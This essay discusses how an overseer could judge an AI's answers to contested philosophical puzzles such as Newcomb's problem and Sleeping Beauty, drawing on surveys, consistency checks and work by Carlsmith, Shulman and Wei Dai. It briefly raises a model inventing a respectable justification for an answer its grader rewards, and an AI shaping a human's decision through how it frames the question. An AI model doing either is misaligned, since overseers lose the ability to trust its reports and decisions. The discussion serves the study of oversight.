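Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. We seem to need a criterion of knowledge before we can tell what we know, and examples of knowledge before we can choose a criterion (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of the Criterion*). Roderick Chisholm distinguished three responses: particularists start from examples, methodists start from a criterion, and sceptics think we can't get started at all (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Roderick M. Chisholm*). In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982),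 he admitted that every solution is unappealing.

A particularist about decision theory might start with the case of the lazy student. Everybody agrees that he should study, so a theory that implies he shouldn't is wrong. But EDT, CDT and FDT all imply that he should study, and people disagree about most of the cases where the three theories differ. A methodist might start with the rule of choosing the act with the best effects and accept whatever follows, but an evidentialist wouldn't accept that rule.

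Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes how philosophers adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Different people can reach different equilibria. Suppose two people both feel that they should take one box in Newcomb's problem and that only the effects of an act matter, a principle that favours taking both boxes. One may keep the judgement and give up the principle, while the other does the reverse. Both end up with consistent views, and an outsider couldn't find a mistake in either person's reasoning.

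AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* says the main obstacle to automating philosophy and wisdom is the lack of a working definition of them. But even without an answer key, an overseer can check several things about an answer.

### Asking the experts

The easiest thing to check is whether experts agree with it. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the overall figures, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post, adds figures for specialists:

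| | All philosophers | Decision theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: one box | 31% | 21% |
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 39% | 73% |
| Sleeping Beauty: one-third | 28% | 54% |
| Sleeping Beauty: one-half | 19% | 8% |

These figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the puzzle well enough. That left 1,071 philosophers for Newcomb's problem and 429 for Sleeping Beauty. About 31% of the Newcomb group and 54% of the Sleeping Beauty group gave some other response, and most of those in the Sleeping Beauty group were undecided. Forty-eight decision theorists responded on Newcomb's problem but only 13 on Sleeping Beauty, of whom seven chose 1/3 and one chose 1/2.

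An overseer who knew these figures would be suspicious of an answer that hardly anyone defends, such as a credence of 9/10 in heads. But for Newcomb's problem, the result depends on who counts as an expert. Two-boxing leads by 8 percentage points among philosophers overall and by 52 among decision theorists, while the most capable language models tend to favour one-boxing. The specialists' larger majority may arise because they know the arguments better, or because people who already find causal reasoning natural are more likely to become specialists.

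The forum post calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and rates other fields by how their members answer it. The only fields that favoured one-boxing were aesthetics and Greek and Roman philosophy. In the latter, 41% of 17 specialists chose one box and 29% chose two. A causalist could use the same figures to rank the fields in the opposite order. Someone who picks experts by their answers can't use the experts' agreement as evidence for those answers.

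Confidence isn't a good guide either. *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review, quotes Nozick's report that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly and each half thought the other was being silly.

### Checking the steps

An overseer can check arithmetic and logic without having an opinion about either puzzle. Suppose a process takes only the opaque box, as Grok did, even when that box can hold at most $1,001, and gives EDT as its reason. EDT supports this choice only if the predictor's reliability is above 2,001/2,002, or about 99.95%. A process that assumed 99% has therefore made a mistake that causalists and evidentialists can both see.

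Answers about Beauty can contain similar mistakes. A process that starts from Lewis's credences and updates in the ordinary way is inconsistent if its answer leaves her credence in heads at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. Keeping it at 1/2, as double-halfers do, requires a different updating rule, and the overseer can check whether the process has one.

The overseer can also compare the process's answers to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. If it recommends one-boxing because of EDT and gives Beauty a credence of 1/3, it is open to Briggs's Dutch book against evidentialist thirders. The overseer can point this out without knowing whether the process should give up EDT or 1/3. A process that recommends one-boxing because of FDT might avoid the Dutch book, since it could choose Beauty's bets as a single policy. The decision theorists in the survey favour two-boxing and 1/3, the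 combination Briggs recommends to causalists, but the figures don't show how many people hold both views.

But the premises can still be wrong. A process could set out both the dominance argument for two boxes and the argument from riches for one box without any error in logic or arithmetic, but because their conclusions conflict, at least one must have a false premise. A process can make almost any argument valid by adding the disputed step as a premise. This helps an overseer see what she would have to accept, but she can't use logic to decide whether to accept it.

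### Asking in a different way

Another check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. While Beauty is awake, the coin landed heads if and only if her present waking is one that follows heads. Halfers and thirders agree that she should have the same credence in both, so a process that answers 1/2 when asked about the coin and 1/3 when asked about the waking has made a mistake by both standards. Similarly, Joyce's psychologist, who pays a million dollars into people's bank accounts, poses essentially the same choice as the predictor with the boxes, so a process that refuses the $1,000 in one case should refuse it in the other.

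An overseer has to know which changes to a problem only change its wording. For example, Beauty should pay less for a ticket if the researchers will cancel Tuesday's. Ackermans found that even the timing of the memory erasure can matter under one way of averaging errors. A process that changed its answer when the timing changed might be unreliable, or it might be responding to a real difference that the overseer had missed.

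The order of the arguments can matter too. Suppose we run a process many times, giving it the case for 1/2 and the case for 1/3 in random order. If it settles on 1/3 in 90% of the runs where that case comes last and in 10% of the others, the order is determining its answer more than the arguments are. An overseer could run a similar test on approximations to HCH by dividing the question among the copies in several ways and checking whether each division leads to the same conclusion.

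A human asked to decide may be just as easy to influence. Carlsmith worries about an AI that can foresee that a human's answer will depend on how it presents the question. Asking the human to decide would then not be neutral, because the AI would have to choose a presentation.

However, a prejudice can also be stable. Kimi's new opinion about cooperating with a copy of oneself, for example, was fairly stable, though it came from training rather than from an argument. And a reasonable person may waver if the arguments seem evenly balanced. It would then be better to be undecided, as 40% of the philosophers were about the Sleeping Beauty problem, than to give a definite answer.

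### Stating the criterion

The overseer can also ask which success criterion the process used. For Newcomb's problem, the answer should state whether the process compared acts or whole theories, and what it held fixed. For Sleeping Beauty, the answer should state whether the process counted wakings or experiments.

This makes it easier to notice when someone changes criterion partway through an argument. Someone might defend EDT by pointing to its followers' average winnings in Newcomb's problem, then dismiss average winnings when EDT's followers lose money on Arntzenius's baseball bets. They would have to explain the difference. Ahmed can do so, because in both cases he compares people who had the same information when they chose. An overseer who disagrees with him can still see that he is applying one criterion consistently.

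A model's stated criterion might not be what produced its answer. If a model has learned to write "one-box" because its grader rewards that answer, it could also learn to add a respectable justification. Carlsmith hopes that researchers can use transparency tools to examine how an AI reasons, as well as what it concludes. The tools might expose an invented justification, but accurately reported reasoning can still be wrong.

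If people can't agree on a criterion, the process can make the criterion part of its answer:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| We compare acts and hold the contents of the boxes fixed | Take both boxes |
| We compare the average winnings of people who made each choice | Take one box |
| A designer chooses a theory before a scan that detects it | Choose a theory that takes one box |
| Beauty wants to minimise her expected total squared error | Her credence in heads should be 1/3 |
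| Beauty wants to minimise her expected average squared error | Her credence in heads should be 1/2 |

Both sides of each dispute can check all of these answers and find mistakes in them. For example, the claim "If a policy-maker chooses everyone's decision theory, one-boxing does better" is false as stated, because one-boxing doesn't do better if the predictor relies on birth records.

"If EDT is correct, take one box" isn't much help when the dispute is about whether EDT is correct. A conditional answer is more useful if its condition is something we can find out, such as when the scan takes place or which of Beauty's tickets the researchers will honour. That may be all an engineer or a gambler needs. But a player who is looking at the boxes already knows when the scan took place. She can agree that taking both boxes is better by one criterion and taking one is better by another, and still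 not know what to do.

### Learning from subjects with answer keys

An overseer could test the reasoner on questions whose answers can be checked and see how often it is right. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes such a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. For example, one might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would find out which AI did best in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust its answers where nobody can verify them.

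Bentham's Bulldog argues that people already know things they can't directly verify, such as that stars go on existing after they leave the visible universe, and claims to know that the thirder answer to Sleeping Beauty is correct. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they could then use for philosophy, even though being right about Newcomb's problem gave their ancestors no reproductive advantage. One reader on Forethought's site replied that we are confident about the stars because of well-tested physics, and that we couldn't have learned about them just by thinking.

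Shulman's plan could produce some evidence about anthropic reasoning. SIA is a fairly simple rule, but many people reject it because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Suppose AIs that kept to simple principles despite counterintuitive implications were much better at physics than AIs that didn't. That would be a reason to take SIA more seriously, if the same habits of reasoning work in both physics and anthropics.

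Bentham's Bulldog accepts that skill at verifiable questions may not carry over to some ethical ones. Reasoning well about verifiable questions might be mostly a matter of finding simple theories that fit the data, while some ethical questions might require the right intuitions to begin with. The essay replies that this approach probably gets us as close to the right answers as we can get. A reader objected that we could at least adjust for the differences between the subjects. The reply was that we could add questions whose answers we can't verify but feel confident about. The reader then asked how we should decide which answers to call right, which is the problem of the criterion again.

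A forecasting test also can't separate causalists from evidentialists on Newcomb's problem, because both expect one-boxers to end up richer. The test could eliminate careless reasoners and still leave the best causalist tied with the best evidentialist. An organiser who made the two camps play for money instead would again have to choose the games. Halfers and thirders do give different forecasts when they wake up, but which forecasts score better depends on how the organiser combines the errors.

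Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that human philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and that developers could use the grades to train better ones. Each generation would then grade the next. The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. Examiners do give high marks to essays they disagree with, so the plan has some chance of working. But Bentham's Bulldog allows graders to treat a sufficiently wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning, and someone who thinks it is absurd to leave $1,000 in a transparent box may conclude that a defender of FDT reasons badly.

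A Forethought podcast on handing important decisions to AI discussed similar doubts. One was whether AIs can evaluate their successors as well as the plan requires. Another was that people who select against answers that look weird to them could end up permanently with something mediocre.

If AIs that reason in very different ways reached the same answer, Bentham's Bulldog would count this as evidence that they had found the truth. It would be better evidence than agreement among models that learned from similar writing. But Bentham's Bulldog also admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good at philosophy. The same might be true of an ideal causalist and an ideal evidentialist, in which case more skill wouldn't bring them closer together.

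### What philosophers are doing

The more philosophy resembles other subjects, the more we can trust an AI's record in them as a guide to its philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson considers philosophy a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from one another. In his view, it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a 2026 forum post, this implies that AIs capable of automating mathematics and natural science could also automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at the same time.

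According to the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory for many years, is more likely to be right. He believes we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. The methods people use in the two subjects look different, so he is suspicious of the assumption that the same AI methods will happen to work equally well for both.

Wei Dai (2023) writes in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that an interest in the scientific method led him to probability theory, which left him with puzzles about copying and forgetting. He looked for clues in decision theory, found that hard too, and began to ask what philosophers were doing when they worked on it. He hasn't made much progress on that question by himself, and is surprised that so few other people are trying to answer it.

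A reply to the 2026 post argues that philosophy seems to lack the kind of formal account we have for mathematics and science. Logic and set theory provide one for mathematics. For science, we have Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that short computer programs can express. Both accounts are imperfect. Another reply adds that mathematicians can define their terms and move on, whereas philosophers have to argue about the terms. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, we could define "opportunity" causally and prove that two-boxers took the best one they had, but Ahmed and the causalists disagree about that definition.

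People did good mathematics long before set theory, so philosophers may be reasoning well without being able to explain how. But an overseer can't use a practice she doesn't understand as a standard for judging new reasoning. If an AI reasoned about Newcomb's problem in an unfamiliar way, she would have trouble telling whether it had improved on human philosophy or stopped doing philosophy.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, instead wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" because some kinds of philosophy may have no objectively correct method. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually, and is more worried about whether they will actually do it.

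He mentions that the wrong approach to decision theory could be catastrophic, because it affects how AIs behave in conflicts and negotiations. But he doesn't think we need to solve it first. We could begin with AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with harder philosophical questions.

Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate. We can't yet check a long-range forecast, but we can practise by grading shorter ones. We never get that kind of feedback in philosophy, and even when people come to agree, we can still ask whether they are right. He suggests training AIs on good examples of human reasoning, having the best human judges evaluate them, and studying how their views change when they have a chance to reflect.

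These methods could help an overseer reject an answer that came from reasoning no human would endorse. But thoughtful humans disagree about whether to take one box or both, so an AI could give either answer and still be reasoning like a human. The overseer would have to decide whose way of reflecting to copy. Carlsmith compares this to asking whose wishes an AI should be aligned with, and leaves both questions open.

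### Whether there is a fact to find

Realists about rational choice think there is a fact about whether the player should take one box or two, and that it doesn't depend on which criterion people find most convenient. If two processes give different answers, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. To a realist overseer, "the right answer" means the true one, and agreement or consistency is at best evidence of it. She must also accept that she might reject the right answer because her own theory is wrong. Oesterheld's view that finding a measure of success is about as hard as finding a theory doesn't trouble her much, since a fact can be hard to discover.

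Others think decision theories are tools for different jobs. An engineer whose program will face predictors that can read it may want a theory that recommends taking one box. A person who wants to know what an act will add to the money already in the boxes may want CDT. On this view, the right answer is the one that suits the overseer's purpose, so a conditional answer is complete, and a plain "one-box" leaves out something she needs to know. Two processes that disagree may both be right if they assumed different purposes, but either can still be wrong if it misunderstands her purpose or recommends a theory that won't achieve it.

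But the player in Newcomb's problem has already said she wants as much money as possible. Causalists and evidentialists accept this and still disagree about what she should choose. Someone who thinks of theories as tools must therefore say that her aim is ambiguous. It could mean adding as much as possible to what she would otherwise have had, or making the choice after which she can expect to be richest. A realist will answer that a rational chooser should pursue only one of these aims. The overseer can't settle this by asking the player to be clearer, because the player may want to know which of the two she ought to care about.

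According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, only about 3% of philosophers in the survey chose "no fact of the matter" about Sleeping Beauty, and another 8% found the question too unclear to answer. But one can believe that there are facts about rationality without thinking that they always select a single answer. In the same survey, 70% of those asked thought two people with the same evidence could rationally disagree. If Beauty's case is like this, 1/2 and 1/3 might both be right. An overseer should then accept either, but she could still object to a calculation that used one at the start and the other at the end.

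Carlsmith also suggests that as our understanding of the world changes, there may be no true answer about whether an old concept still applies, only our tendency to keep using it or give it up. The concept of a free choice might be like this when someone has already predicted our choice. The right answer to Newcomb's problem would then be the one we would reach by reflecting in our own way. An overseer could be mistaken about that answer, and people who reflect differently could have different right answers.

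One reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Wei Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it. Another reader argued that the lack of a correct way would make the work more urgent, because people would need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorsed before handing questions over to smarter AIs. A realist can hope that a better reasoner will discover which decision theory is true, but if none is true, that reasoner will still need someone to explain what they want a decision theory for.
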